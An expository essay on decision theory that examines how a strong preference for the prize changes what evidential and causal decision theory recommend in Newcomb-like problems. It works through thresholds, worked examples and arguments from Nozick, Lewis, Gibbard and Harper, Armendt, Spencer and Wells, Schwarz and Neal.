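# Should You Take Both Boxes When You Care Greatly About the Prize? Strong Preferences in Newcomb-like Problems

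## What is a Newcomb-like problem, and where does a strong preference enter it?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will bring. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophy in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box that holds a small sum. The closed box holds a fortune if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor filled the closed box or left it empty before the agent began to choose, so the choice cannot change what is inside. Taking only the closed box (one-boxing) is still evidence that it holds the fortune, and taking both (two-boxing) is evidence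 that it does not.

A choice is Newcomb-like if an act is evidence about a state of the world that the act cannot influence. The choice need not involve money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature is that an inferior act is correlated with a good state that it does nothing to promote, as in medical cases where a single cause produces both an illness and a tempting habit. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays, adds the Calvinist, for whom resisting temptation is evidence of a place in heaven that no present act can win or lose. People in such situations may care enormously about the state they cannot influence and very little about the pleasure on offer. It is not obvious which option such a strong preference should favor, if it bears on the choice at all.

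### Nozick's two tables

Nozick restated the problem in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a *Scientific American* column that Gardner handed over to him so that he could answer readers' letters. A Being has correctly predicted the agent's choices in many other situations, and many other people's choices in this one. If the Being expects the agent to take both boxes or to choose at random, it leaves the second box empty. If it expects the agent to take only the second box, it puts $1 million in it. The agent knows all of this. Nozick gave no figure for the Being's reliability and wrote only of "enormous confidence" in it.

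| | Closed box full | Closed box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column, the bottom figure is $1,000 larger than the top one. Taking both boxes therefore dominates, because it does better in every state and the agent cannot influence which state holds. Nozick also printed a second table, which arranges the same four sums by whether the Being predicts correctly. If the prediction is correct, one box pays $1,000,000 and two boxes pay $1,000. If it is incorrect, one box pays nothing and two boxes pay $1,001,000. Neither choice dominates in this table, and since the Being is almost always right, the first column has nearly all the probability and one-boxing looks far better. Of the first 148 letters to the magazine, 89 favoured taking only the closed box and 37 favoured taking both.

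So the same facts support opposite conclusions, and which one we reach depends a good deal on how we divide up the possibilities and what probabilities we assign to them.

### What EDT and CDT calculate

An *act* is one of the agent's options. A *state* is a way the world might be, such as the closed box being full. An act and a state together determine an *outcome*, which is what the agent ends up with. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and *credence* is the agent's degree of belief in something, from 0 to 1. An act's *expected utility* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by a credence.

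The credence in a state has to be able to vary with the act. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who reasons that she should not study because, whether she passes or fails her exam, she would have had more fun not studying. Her reasoning has the form of a dominance argument, but it is bad because studying changes her chance of passing. If she is 90% confident of passing when she studies and 20% confident when she does not, then on the textbook's utilities studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6.

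For the student, studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it, so there is no need to choose between the two. In a Newcomb-like problem, an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each state by the agent's credence in it given the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the agent's unconditional credence in states that it cannot influence, which is the same for every act. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write both theories in one notation, dividing each state into factors upstream of the act, which the agent cannot affect, and factors downstream, which it can. The two formulas treat downstream factors identically and differ only in whether they weight an upstream factor by its probability given the act or by its unconditional probability.

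In Newcomb's problem, the content of the closed box is settled before the agent acts, and the content and the act together determine the outcome, so the formulas are short. The EDT figures below come from Neal (2026), *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, and are for a predictor who is right 90% of the time, with utility equal to dollars. In the CDT column, *p* is the agent's credence, whatever its value, that the closed box is full.

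| | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Value of act A | Sum over states S of Pr(S given A) × u(A and S) | Sum over states S of Pr(S) × u(A and S) |
| One box | 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000 | *p* × 1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000 | *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000 |
| Higher value | One box, by 799,000 | Both boxes, by 1,000 |

An agent using CDT does not need to know *p*, because taking both boxes is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is. At *p* = 0.1, one-boxing is worth 100,000 and two-boxing 101,000. At *p* = 0.9, the values are 900,000 and 901,000. As Nozick pointed out to the letter writers, someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to go home with $1,000 and still thinks it best to take both boxes.

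The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described the EDT figure as a measure of an act's *news value*, or how good it would be to learn that one is going to perform it. They described the CDT figure as a measure of the act's *efficacy*, or how well it serves the agent's goals.

### Putting a size on the preference

Write *M* for the value to the agent of the closed box being full rather than empty, and *k* for the value of the small sure gain. Write *R* for the predictor's reliability, the probability that the prediction is right given either act. Then let *d* be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. It measures how much the act reveals about the box. With *R* the same for both acts, *d* equals 2*R* − 1, so a 90% predictor gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A predictor who spots 95% of one-boxers but only 70% of two-boxers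 would give 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. In the table above, EDT's margin of 799,000 is 0.8 × *M* less *k*, and CDT's margin is just *k*. (At these stakes EDT favours one box whenever *R* is above 0.5005.)

An outcome preference is strong when *M* is very large compared with *k*. Both are amounts of utility, so the ratio of the dollar sums is only a rough guide to their ratio. Someone who needs exactly a million dollars for an operation may value the money in the closed box at far more than a thousand times the money in the open one.

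The same variables apply to cases without money. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a toy model of a person who wrongly believes that smoking does no harm and that one gene causes both the wish to smoke and cancer. Being free of cancer is worth 10 to this person, smoking is worth 1, and their credence in cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. So *M* is 10, *k* is 1 and *d* is 0.6. Under EDT, smoking scores −7 and abstaining −2. Under CDT, smoking scores 1 more than abstaining, just as two-boxing scored $1,000 more than one-boxing.

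William Riker, a political scientist, suggested in his letter that people who choose differently in Newcomb's problem only have different utility curves for money, which is close to saying that one-boxers are the people with the larger *M*. Nozick answered that these people need not differ in how they choose among ordinary gambles, which are used to measure utility curves. Two people can therefore value a million dollars identically by every usual test and still disagree about whether to take both boxes. Riker's suggestion may fit some of the letter writers, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement.

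### What the agent will see, and when

The agent opens the closed box after choosing, so it learns the fact it cares about only once the choice is over. It can't affect that fact at any time. The fact is "observable" only in this sense. If the agent could look inside the box before choosing, this would be a different problem.

The physicist Mohan Kalelkar wrote to the magazine that the content of the box might be indefinite until the agent opens it, like the path of an electron that could have gone through either of two slits. Nozick replied by imagining that the far side of the box is transparent and that somebody has been staring into it for a week. This change seems to leave the agent's decision as it was, but it makes Kalelkar's suggestion hard to sustain, because the onlooker can see whether the million is there.

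### Conditions for a genuine case

Small changes to the story can remove the conflict between the two theories without anyone noticing, which is why Neal sets out thirteen conditions for the original problem. These bear most on a strong preference:

- The predictor predicts and fills the box before the agent deliberates, and nobody can alter the contents afterwards.
- Nothing acts backwards in time. The predictor belongs to the physical world and works from evidence about the agent, with no direct view of the future.
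- The agent has time to think after the predictor has finished, and may change its mind.
- The agent believes that the prediction is correct with probability *R* given either act, and nothing else it knows, including its own inclinations, should shift that belief.
- The agent values the outcomes only for what they pay. It plays once and does not care about the predictor's wealth or about what other players receive.

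The condition on the agent's private knowledge is easy to break. Neal takes an example from Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant one question: is she a graduate student in philosophy? She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer that the closed box is empty before she has decided anything, and her choice adds no further evidence. What she already knows *screens off* her act from the content of the box, and EDT then joins CDT in recommending both boxes. (The tickle defence is the argument that knowing one's own desires and beliefs would have the same effect.)

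Not everyone defines these problems as Neal does. According to Gallow's review, contributors to a single volume use the name "Newcomb's problem" for different things. José Luis Bermúdez reserves it for cases in which EDT and CDT disagree. Huw Price and Yang Liu hold that the agent should regard its choice as causing the earlier prediction. Both theories then recommend one-boxing, so by Bermúdez's definition the case isn't a Newcomb problem. Some of this disagreement is only about a label, but the question of causation is substantive, because if the choice did influence the prediction, the agent could bring about *M*, and CDT would count it too.

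### What exactly does the agent care about?

Writers often add details to ensure that only the payoff matters to the agent. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the open box burns up if the agent leaves it behind, so nobody else can have it, and the predictor adds a dollar's worth of clean electricity to the economy for every dollar it uses. These details are needed because "caring greatly about the outcome" can describe several different agents, and the right advice depends on which of them is choosing.

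The agent that matters most here has a strong preference about what is in the box. It wants the million to be there or, in the gene case, wants not to have the gene. *M* measures this preference, which produces the conflict in the tables.

Another agent cares about whether the prediction matches the act. Isaac Asimov wrote to *Scientific American* that he would take both boxes without hesitation, because he would rather prove God fallible than be rich. Nozick remarked that nobody had written in to recommend one-boxing on the ground that it yields either a million dollars or proof that the Being is fallible. Let *w* be the extra value of the prediction being wrong. If the box is full, two-boxing beats one-boxing by *k* + *w*. If the box is empty, the predictor foresaw two-boxing, so its advantage is only *k* − *w*. This is negative when *w* exceeds *k*, and two-boxing then no longer dominates.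 CDT's advice now depends on how likely the agent thinks the box is to be full. An agent that is nearly sure the box is empty should take only the closed box, since that is how to make the prediction false. The advice may also change as the agent deliberates, because its estimate can change. Under EDT, *w* makes no difference if *R* is the same for both acts, because each then has the same chance of proving the predictor wrong.

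In his letter, Asimov also valued two-boxing as a gesture, "a snap of the finger in the face of the Almighty", even if the box turned out to be empty. A value that the act has in either state adds to *k*.

An agent can also want the experience of good news. *A Response to Prelec* discusses a distinction between *outcome utility* and *diagnostic utility*, which is roughly the pleasure or pain of what an act reveals. In one of its cases, a former smoker considers smoking a single cigarette, which would have positive outcome utility but negative diagnostic utility. Suppose that the agent in Newcomb's problem must wait an hour before opening the closed box, and that an hour of being nearly sure of a million is worth *g* more to it than an hour of being nearly sure of nothing. One-boxing causes that pleasure, so CDT counts *g* just as EDT does, and recommends one-boxing if *g* is greater than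 *k*.

This desire for good news differs from news value, the quantity that EDT ranks acts by, though the two are easy to confuse. Even for an agent that feels nothing while it waits, the EDT formula gives 900,000 for one-boxing and 101,000 for two-boxing.

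## What do the two theories advise as the preference grows stronger?

Under EDT, a stronger preference for a full box eventually makes one-boxing the better choice, provided the act is any evidence of what the box contains. CDT's advice stays the same however large *M* becomes. Both results follow from the expected utility formulas. The derivations and worked figures below are original unless a source is named.

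### From the formulas to a threshold

Let an empty closed box, taken alone, be worth 0. Write *a* for the probability that the closed box is full given one-boxing, and *b* for the probability that it is full given two-boxing, so that *d* is *a* − *b*. Under EDT:

- One-boxing is worth *aM*.
- Two-boxing is worth *bM* + *k*, because the agent gets the small gain in either state.
- One-boxing is therefore better by *aM* − *bM* − *k*, which is *Md* − *k*.

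EDT recommends one-boxing when this margin is positive, that is, when *d* exceeds *k*/*M*. If *R* is the same for both acts, *d* is 2*R* − 1, so the condition becomes *R* > 1/2 + *k*/(2*M*).

CDT uses the agent's unconditional credence *p* in place of both *a* and *b*. One-boxing is then worth *pM* and two-boxing is worth *pM* + *k*, so two-boxing is worth *k* more, whatever the value of *M*.

The payoff table shows why. *M* appears in both rows of the full-box column, so the agent gets it in that state whichever act it chooses. CDT gives that column the same probability for both acts, so *M* can't affect which act ranks higher. EDT gives the column a higher probability in the one-boxing row, so a larger *M* raises the value of one-boxing more than that of two-boxing.

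In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) gave an equivalent threshold for EDT. He averaged the predictor's reliability given one act and its reliability given the other, and found that the two theories disagree when this average exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. If value is proportional to money, the threshold is 0.5005, which he thought "not a very high standard of reliability". Lewis would take the thousand however reliable the prediction was.

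The average matters because a predictor can be right nearly all the time and still provide no evidence. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor predicts that everyone will. It is right 99% of the time, but it is right about every two-boxer and wrong about every one-boxer, so its average accuracy across the two groups is 0.5 and *d* is zero. The closed box is always empty, and EDT recommends two-boxing no matter how large *M* is. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, makes the same point by first describing the boxes without a predictor. The two theories agree on taking both boxes in that case and disagree only once he adds the evidential link.

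### How low the threshold is

This table gives the thresholds for a prize of $1,000,000, with utility equal to dollars and *R* the same for both acts.

| Open box holds | EDT one-boxes if *R* exceeds | EDT's margin for one box at *R* = 0.9 | CDT's margin for two boxes at any *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.5000005 | $799,999 | $1 |
| $1,000 | 0.5005 | $799,000 | $1,000 |
| $100,000 | 0.55 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
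| $900,000 | 0.95 | −$100,000 | $900,000 |

In the last row, EDT recommends taking both boxes because a 90% accurate predictor isn't reliable enough to favour one-boxing. Lewis noted that when *r* is high, the two theories may agree. If the open box holds as much as the closed box might, EDT never favours one-boxing, even with a perfect predictor.

If we hold the predictor fixed and increase the preference, EDT switches to one-boxing once *M* is greater than *k*/*d*. The prize must be worth more than 1.25 times the sure gain with a 90% predictor, and more than 50 times with a 51% predictor. In the earlier smoking example, where *d* was 0.6, the switch comes at about 1.67. A person who valued being free of cancer at 1.5 times the pleasure of smoking would smoke under EDT, while the person in the example, who valued it at 10 times, would abstain.

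*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) recounts a numerical example of this kind from Nozick. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them had a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people intellectually inclined. The son slightly prefers graduate school to a career in baseball. School is worth −20 to him if he has the disease and 100 if he does not, and baseball is worth −25 and 95, so *M* is 120 and *k* is 5. EDT recommends baseball if choosing school would raise his credence in having the disease by more than 5/120, or about 4 percentage points. Nozick called this recommendation "perfectly wild".

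It's unclear how many people who favour one-boxing would accept so low a threshold. Neal quotes Nozick, who presumed in 1969 that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. At that reliability and the usual stakes, EDT still values one-boxing at $199,000 more than two-boxing. Neal believes Nozick was wrong and that many people would leave the thousand, but neither offers data. If Nozick was right, then many people who one-box against a near-perfect predictor are not maximizing EDT's expected utility, but responding to something about near-certainty.

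### Strong compared with what?

Multiplying every utility in the problem by ten also multiplies EDT's margin, *Md* − *k*, and CDT's margin, *k*, by ten, so neither changes sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorems which derive utilities from an agent's preferences do so only after a scale is chosen, so nothing in the agent's choices corresponds to the absolute size of the numbers. A preference for a full box can therefore be strong only relative to the preference for the sure gain. A person who feels everything intensely, including small pleasures, faces the same decision as a placid person with the same ratio of *M* to *k*.

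Lewis allowed that *r*, the inverse of this ratio, might be somewhat above 0.001 if additional money is worth less to people who already have more. For example, if someone has $10,000 in savings and their utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the extra $1,000 is worth nearly a hundred times as much to them when the closed box is empty as when it is full, so *k* is no longer a single number. EDT's threshold still rises only to about 0.505. CDT still recommends both boxes, because the extra money has some value whether the closed box is full or empty.

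In a more extreme case, a debtor needs $1,000 by midnight and has no use for anything more. Taking both boxes certainly covers the debt, while taking just the closed box covers it only if that box is full. EDT recommends two-boxing whenever the predictor is less than perfect, because the million is worth no more to the debtor than the thousand.

### When the small gain shrinks to nothing

As *k* falls towards zero, so does EDT's threshold for *d*. At *k* = 0, EDT recommends one-boxing if the act is even the slightest evidence of a full box. CDT recommends two-boxing for every positive *k*, even a single cent, and is indifferent only when *k* is zero. Neal discusses a variant in which the open box is always empty, and notes that CDT then gives no reason to take it or to leave it.

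The agent may instead give the prize *absolute priority*, ranking acts by the probability that the closed box is full and using the small gain only to break ties. Under CDT, even this agent takes both boxes, because the relevant probability is *p* for both acts and the small gain always breaks the tie. Under EDT, there is no tie unless *d* is zero, so the agent one-boxes regardless of the small gain. The Calvinist from the previous section might put heaven above any quantity of earthly pleasure. CDT would still recommend giving in to the temptation, since resisting does nothing to secure a place there.

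If *M* is made infinite to represent absolute priority, the two acts come out equal under both theories. Under CDT, *p* times infinity equals *p* times infinity plus *k*, and under EDT, 90% of infinity equals 10% of infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives Pascal's Wager as an example of a problem for which decision theory needs some way to handle infinite utilities. Ranking the acts by probability first avoids the difficulty in this case.

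Reducing *k* also makes CDT's advice more sensitive to the agent's beliefs about causation. *M* cancels out of CDT's comparison only if the agent is certain that its choice cannot affect the box. Suppose it has a small credence *e* that its choice determines the contents, so that one-boxing would fill the box and two-boxing would empty it. The value CDT assigns to one-boxing then exceeds that of two-boxing by *eM* − *k*, so CDT recommends one-boxing if *e* is greater than *k*/*M*. This is EDT's threshold with *e* in place of *d*. A credence just over one in a thousand is enough at the usual stakes, and just over one in a million is enough with $1 in the open box.

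Neal's conditions exclude such doubts, because his participants ignore the possibility that they have misunderstood the setup. Someone whose life depended on the closed box might find that possibility hard to ignore. So a strong preference could lead a person who follows CDT to one-box, but for the ordinary causal reason that one-boxing might have a small chance of bringing about something very valuable.

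### An agent who wants the box to be empty

A strong preference can also favour two-boxing under EDT. Suppose that a rich uncle has promised the agent $2 million if the closed box turns out to be empty. The agent would like the million in the box but prefers the uncle's money, so *M* is now −$1,000,000. With a 90% predictor, one-boxing is worth $1,100,000 under EDT and two-boxing is worth $1,901,000. The margin for two-boxing is $801,000, which is the $800,000 value of the evidence plus the $1,000 in the open box. The margin increases as *M* becomes more negative.

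CDT also recommends two-boxing, by its usual margin of $1,000. The theories agree here because two-boxing both gains the $1,000 and is evidence that the agent will get what it wants. When the preference is strong, EDT recommends whichever act provides that evidence, which in the standard problem is one-boxing, even though it gives up the $1,000.

### An agent who wants the prediction to be wrong

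CDT's indifference to *M* does not extend to every strong preference about the outcome. Recall the agent that gains an extra *w* from seeing the predictor proved wrong, for which two-boxing is better by *k* + *w* if the box is full and by *k* − *w* if it is empty. Weighting these by *p* and 1 − *p* gives CDT's margin for two-boxing:

*p*(*k* + *w*) + (1 − *p*)(*k* − *w*) = *k* + *w*(2*p* − 1)

The margin now depends on *p*, though still not on *M*. It is zero when *p* = 1/2 − *k*/(2*w*), and CDT recommends one-boxing when *p* is lower.

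An agent's own plans are evidence about *p*. Its credence that the box is full should be 1 − *R* if it is sure it will take both boxes, and *R* if it is sure it will take only one. The table uses *R* = 0.9, *k* = 1,000 and *w* = 1,000,000.

| What the agent expects to do | *p* | CDT's margin for two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly take both boxes | 0.1 | −799,000 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.5 | 1,000 |
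| Certainly take one box | 0.9 | 801,000 |

Whether the agent expects to take one box or both, the other option looks better, so settling on either gives the agent a reason to switch.

This does not happen for every positive *w*. When the agent is sure that it will take both boxes, the margin is *k* − *wd*, so two-boxing remains stable as long as *w* is less than *k*/*d*, which is $1,250 in the example. When *w* is between $1,000 and $1,250, two-boxing no longer dominates but is still stable. CDT's advice becomes unstable when *w* reaches *k*/*d*, and EDT's advice changes when *M* reaches the same value.

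Asimov is an awkward example of such an agent. In the letter that Craig quotes, he calls proving God wrong "far more important" than gaining the million, and he expects God to have foreseen his choice and left the second box empty. But if the box is empty, God predicted two-boxing, and only one-boxing would prove Him wrong. Given those values and beliefs, CDT recommends one-boxing, but Asimov intended to take both boxes. Taking both would make sense only if he valued the gesture of defiance enough.

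A bet can give the same preference to someone with no feelings about the predictor. Neal examines the philosopher Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which the agent chooses boxes and then bets on whether the prediction was right. A bet against the predictor wins $75 if the prediction was wrong and loses $25 if it was right, so *w* is $100 for an agent who plans to make that bet. With *b* dollars in the open box, Neal finds that the agent is indifferent when *p* is 1/2 − *b*/200, which matches the formula above. He imagines an agent repeatedly pressing a button to change its tentative choice until an unseen timer runs out. The final choice would be more or less random, and he doubts that any realistic predictor could foresee it.

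Under EDT, *w* cancels out only when the predictor's reliability, *R*, is the same for both acts. The predictor who spots 95% of one-boxers and 70% of two-boxers is wrong about 5% of one-boxers and 30% of two-boxers, so *w* adds 0.25*w* more to the expected value of two-boxing than to that of one-boxing. At the usual stakes, EDT recommends two-boxing once *w* exceeds about $2.6 million.

### Death in Damascus

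Gibbard and Harper gave the best-known case of this instability in 1978, and Armendt (2019) works through it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo. Suppose the man knows that Death's appointment book is based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance, and that he will die only if the book names the city he is in.

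This man wants above all for the prediction to be wrong. If he thinks the book probably names Damascus, CDT recommends Aleppo. As he becomes confident that he will go to Aleppo, he comes to think the book names Aleppo, and Damascus looks better. Armendt points out that under plausible assumptions, these swings settle down and the man ends with a credence of 1/2 in each city. The two options then look equally good. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, growing confidence that one will take both boxes gives no reason to do anything else.

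EDT can treat the story much more simply. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) gives survival a utility of 1,000, adds a very small penalty for the journey and makes Death a perfect predictor. The merchant then can't escape whatever he does, so EDT recommends staying in Damascus to avoid the penalty, however much he values his life.

Armendt does not think the instability counts against CDT. On his view, a rational choice should use all of the agent's relevant beliefs at the time of choosing, including what the agent has learned by deliberating. He applies this to an objection from Andy Egan. In Egan's example, Mary is thinking of shooting a rival. She believes she would hit him, but she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan objects that CDT recommends shooting even though she should expect to miss. Armendt answers that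 CDT recommends shooting only on her initial beliefs, and that once she expects to shoot, it recommends holding back. This seems right about which beliefs to use, but it leaves the man in Damascus with two equally good options and no reason to pick either. Whichever he picks, he will then think the other city would have been safer.

Tossing a coin would help him if Death could not predict how it would land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, what to do when no option is stable remains an open problem for CDT. One proposal it describes, from Gallow and from David Barnett, is to suppose that the agent takes each option in turn, and compare how much better or worse that option then looks than the alternative. In the table above, two-boxing falls short by 799,000 and one-boxing by 801,000, so the proposal favours two-boxing by 2,000. This gap is 2*k*, so it stays the same however large *w*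 becomes.

In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer consider a problem that poses a greater challenge to people who favour CDT. An agent can take one of two boxes, which hold $100 between them, or an envelope containing $40. The $100 is distributed so as to frustrate an agent who goes for a box. The expected contents of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Yet some decision theorists think it rational to take the envelope here and also to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems and argue that these judgments are very hard to reconcile.

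## Why take both boxes, however much the prize matters?

Causalists argue that the closed box already either holds the million or doesn't, and that wanting the million more won't put it there. CDT's formula also implies that you should take both boxes, but that gives one-boxers who reject the formula no reason to agree. Defenders of CDT have therefore looked for arguments from premises one-boxers might also accept.

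### Asking what would happen

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) hold that someone weighing a major decision should ask, for each act, what would happen if they performed it. The answers are counterfactuals, such as "if I took both boxes, I would get $1,000". An act's utility is then the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the act would lead to it.

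The philosopher Kevin Dorst sets out an argument for two-boxing. A state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold after one of them exactly when it would hold after the other. Whether the closed box is full is causally independent of the agent's choice, so the agent has the same credence, *p*, that the box would be full whichever act it imagines performing. In Dorst's example, payoffs of $0, $1,000, $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 have utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101. The extra thousand is worth 10 to someone who would otherwise have nothing and only 1 to a millionaire. One-boxing has an expected utility of 100*p* and two-boxing has 101*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so two-boxing is ahead by 10 − 9*p*, which is at least 1. If we raise the two large utilities from 100 and 101 to 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, two-boxing is still ahead by 10 − 9*p*.

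David Lewis stated the theory using *dependency hypotheses*, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does. One such account includes the claim "The box is full, so I would get a million from one box and $1,001,000 from two." In a 1981 passage that Neal quotes, Lewis insisted on using unconditional credences in these hypotheses. Otherwise, the calculation would credit one-boxing with a million that it did nothing to produce.

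### Dominance without the mistake

The dominance argument has the advantage of using no probabilities, but it needs a restriction, as the example of the student who argued herself out of studying showed. Spencer and Wells make the same point in *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) with an example adapted from James Joyce, another leading defender of CDT. An extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Not paying dominates paying, yet she should obviously pay to avoid a $1,000 repair.

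The reasoning fails because her payment affects the windshield. Spencer and Wells therefore define *causal dominance*, which compares acts only across states that the agent knows it cannot influence. The contents of the closed box are such a state, but the condition of the windshield is not. Two-boxing causally dominates one-boxing for any *M*, because the two acts are always compared within the same state.

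Spencer and Wells favour two-boxing but reject causal dominance as a general rule of rational choice. In one of their cases, a firefighter works out the expected value of entering a building by each of three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which was which. They argue that she should take the middle door, although it does not have the highest expected value on her own credences. They also think that the agent should take the envelope in the problem that Borchert and Spencer later combined with Newcomb's. They then build variants of these cases in which the rational option is causally dominated.

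They replace the principle with one about the *actual value* of an option, which is the value of the outcome it would really lead to. They hold that a quantity can guide a choice only if the agent has *stable access* to it. The agent must be in a position to know, of some option, that it is best by that measure, and must still be in a position to know this on the supposition that it takes that option. In the envelope problem, an agent leaning towards one box has reason to think the money is in the other, so it lacks stable access. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing, and it still knows this if it decides to take both boxes. It may be nearly certain that it will miss the million, but it knows that one-boxing would have left it poorer.

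### The friend who can see inside

Suppose the onlooker who can see through the transparent far side of the box is a friend who wants the agent to do well but may not speak. Whether she sees the million or nothing, she will hope the agent takes both boxes. The agent knows this without hearing from her, so it seems that it should do what she would advise. She would give the same advice if the agent's life depended on the million, because one-boxing would not help whether or not the million is there.

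Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, finds this argument persuasive. His post is part of a series on Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, which defends EDT. He calls the principle behind the friend's advice *General Preference Reflection*: if you prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B before you know the answer. He also describes a special case, where the question covers all the relevant facts: if you know that A is objectively better than B, you should prefer A. According to Schwarz, an evidentialist may find this special case unintelligible, because the facts would include what the agent is going to do, and the probabilities given any other act might then be undefined. The general principle is harder to dismiss this way, since it also applies to ordinary questions, such as what a box contains.

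One reason to accept the principle is that breaking it makes plans hard to keep. Suppose an agent using EDT registers a choice, learns what is in the closed box, and may then switch for a $10 fee. At the start, it prefers the plan of taking one box and not switching. But it can foresee that it will pay to switch whatever it learns, because by then switching is no longer evidence about the closed box, and the open box is worth $1,000.

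The principle fails if "prefer" means "would find it better news". Suppose a relative has had an operation at one of two hospitals, and you do not know which hospital it was or whether the case was mild or severe.

| | Survival, mild cases | Survival, severe cases | Share of cases that are severe | Survival overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 95% | 50% | 90% | 54.5% |
| Hospital B | 90% | 40% | 10% | 85% |

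If you knew whether your relative's case was mild or severe, it would be better news either way that they were at hospital A. But if you don't know, hospital B is much better news, because most patients there are not very ill. (The figures are invented, but the pattern is Simpson's paradox, which Ahmed uses for the same purpose.) A doctor choosing where to send a patient should still choose A, if the difference within each row is due to the care.

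Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Two-boxing is better news by $1,000 whether the box is full or empty, but one-boxing is better news overall because the box is more likely to be full given that you one-box. In CDT, the probabilities of the two states don't depend on the act, so an act that is better in both states must be better on average. Schwarz therefore thinks the failure counts against reading preference as news value, not against the principle itself. He believes CDT satisfies the principle in general but offers no proof.

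Ahmed argues that the principle has counterexamples even on an ordinary reading. Before a battle, a soldier can spend his money on armour, which would greatly improve his chances of survival, or on drink. He should buy the armour. Suppose a time-traveller then tells him whether he will survive. If he will die, the armour is a waste of money, and if he will live, he doesn't need it. So he should prefer drink whichever answer he hears, but armour if he hears neither.

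Schwarz does not share these intuitions. If a soldier hears that he will die and decides against armour, he should think it quite likely that he will die of a wound the armour would have stopped. He then has reason to regret his decision, but he would also have reason to regret deciding to buy the armour. News that he will survive is less troubling, but armour might still prevent an injury. Schwarz expects people to divide over this example much as they divide over Newcomb's problem, so it would be useless for persuading either side.

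A difference between the cases also weakens the counterexample. The soldier's survival depends on whether he wears armour, while the contents of the box do not depend on what the agent takes. A causalist could restrict Preference Reflection to questions about things the agent can't influence, which would exclude the time-traveller's case but not the friend's. But the restricted principle relies on causation, and an evidentialist may reasonably ask why causation should matter there.

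### A predictor that could exist

Some philosophers distrust all of this because the predictor is so strange. Ahmed wrote that no real person has ever faced Newcomb's problem or ever will, and José Luis Bermúdez challenged his colleagues to describe a complete case in which a rational agent could have the required beliefs. Neal responds with a case in which the predictor is good at statistics.

This predictor sorts people into categories. One might consist of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. The traits need not cause anyone's choice, as long as people in different categories choose differently on average. The predictor must know how common each category is and what share of its members would take one box. It can learn the first by counting, but the second is harder to learn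 because people may not do what they say they would. Neal's solution is for the predictor to commit fraud. It tells a sample of people that they are in a real Newcomb problem with a given reliability, perhaps bribes others to vouch for it, and records what the sample chooses. If the results don't allow predictions as reliable as it claimed, it tries a lower figure on new people, and repeats this until the claim matches the results. It can then run the problem honestly.

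Suppose that 5% of people in one category take one box, and 55% in another do. The first category contains 80% of people and the second contains 20%. If the predictor goes by the majority in each category, it is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. If it instead predicts one-boxing for everybody in the second category and for a random 13.9% of people in the first, it is right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. This is far less accurate than Nozick's Being, but at the usual stakes, one-boxing is still worth $539,000 more than two-boxing according to EDT.

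Neal mostly examines what the participant may know. If they know their own category and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from it, their choice adds no evidence, as with the philosophy student on the game show. If they don't know their category, their choice is evidence of it, and they should expect the prediction to be right with probability *R*. Their choice can also be evidence if they know their category but not how its members tend to choose, because it is a sample of one from that category and so is some evidence of what the predictor has found there. Neal shows that their confidence in the prediction should again be exactly *R* if nothing else distinguishes the categories, for example if all are equally common and the participant has the same expectations about each.

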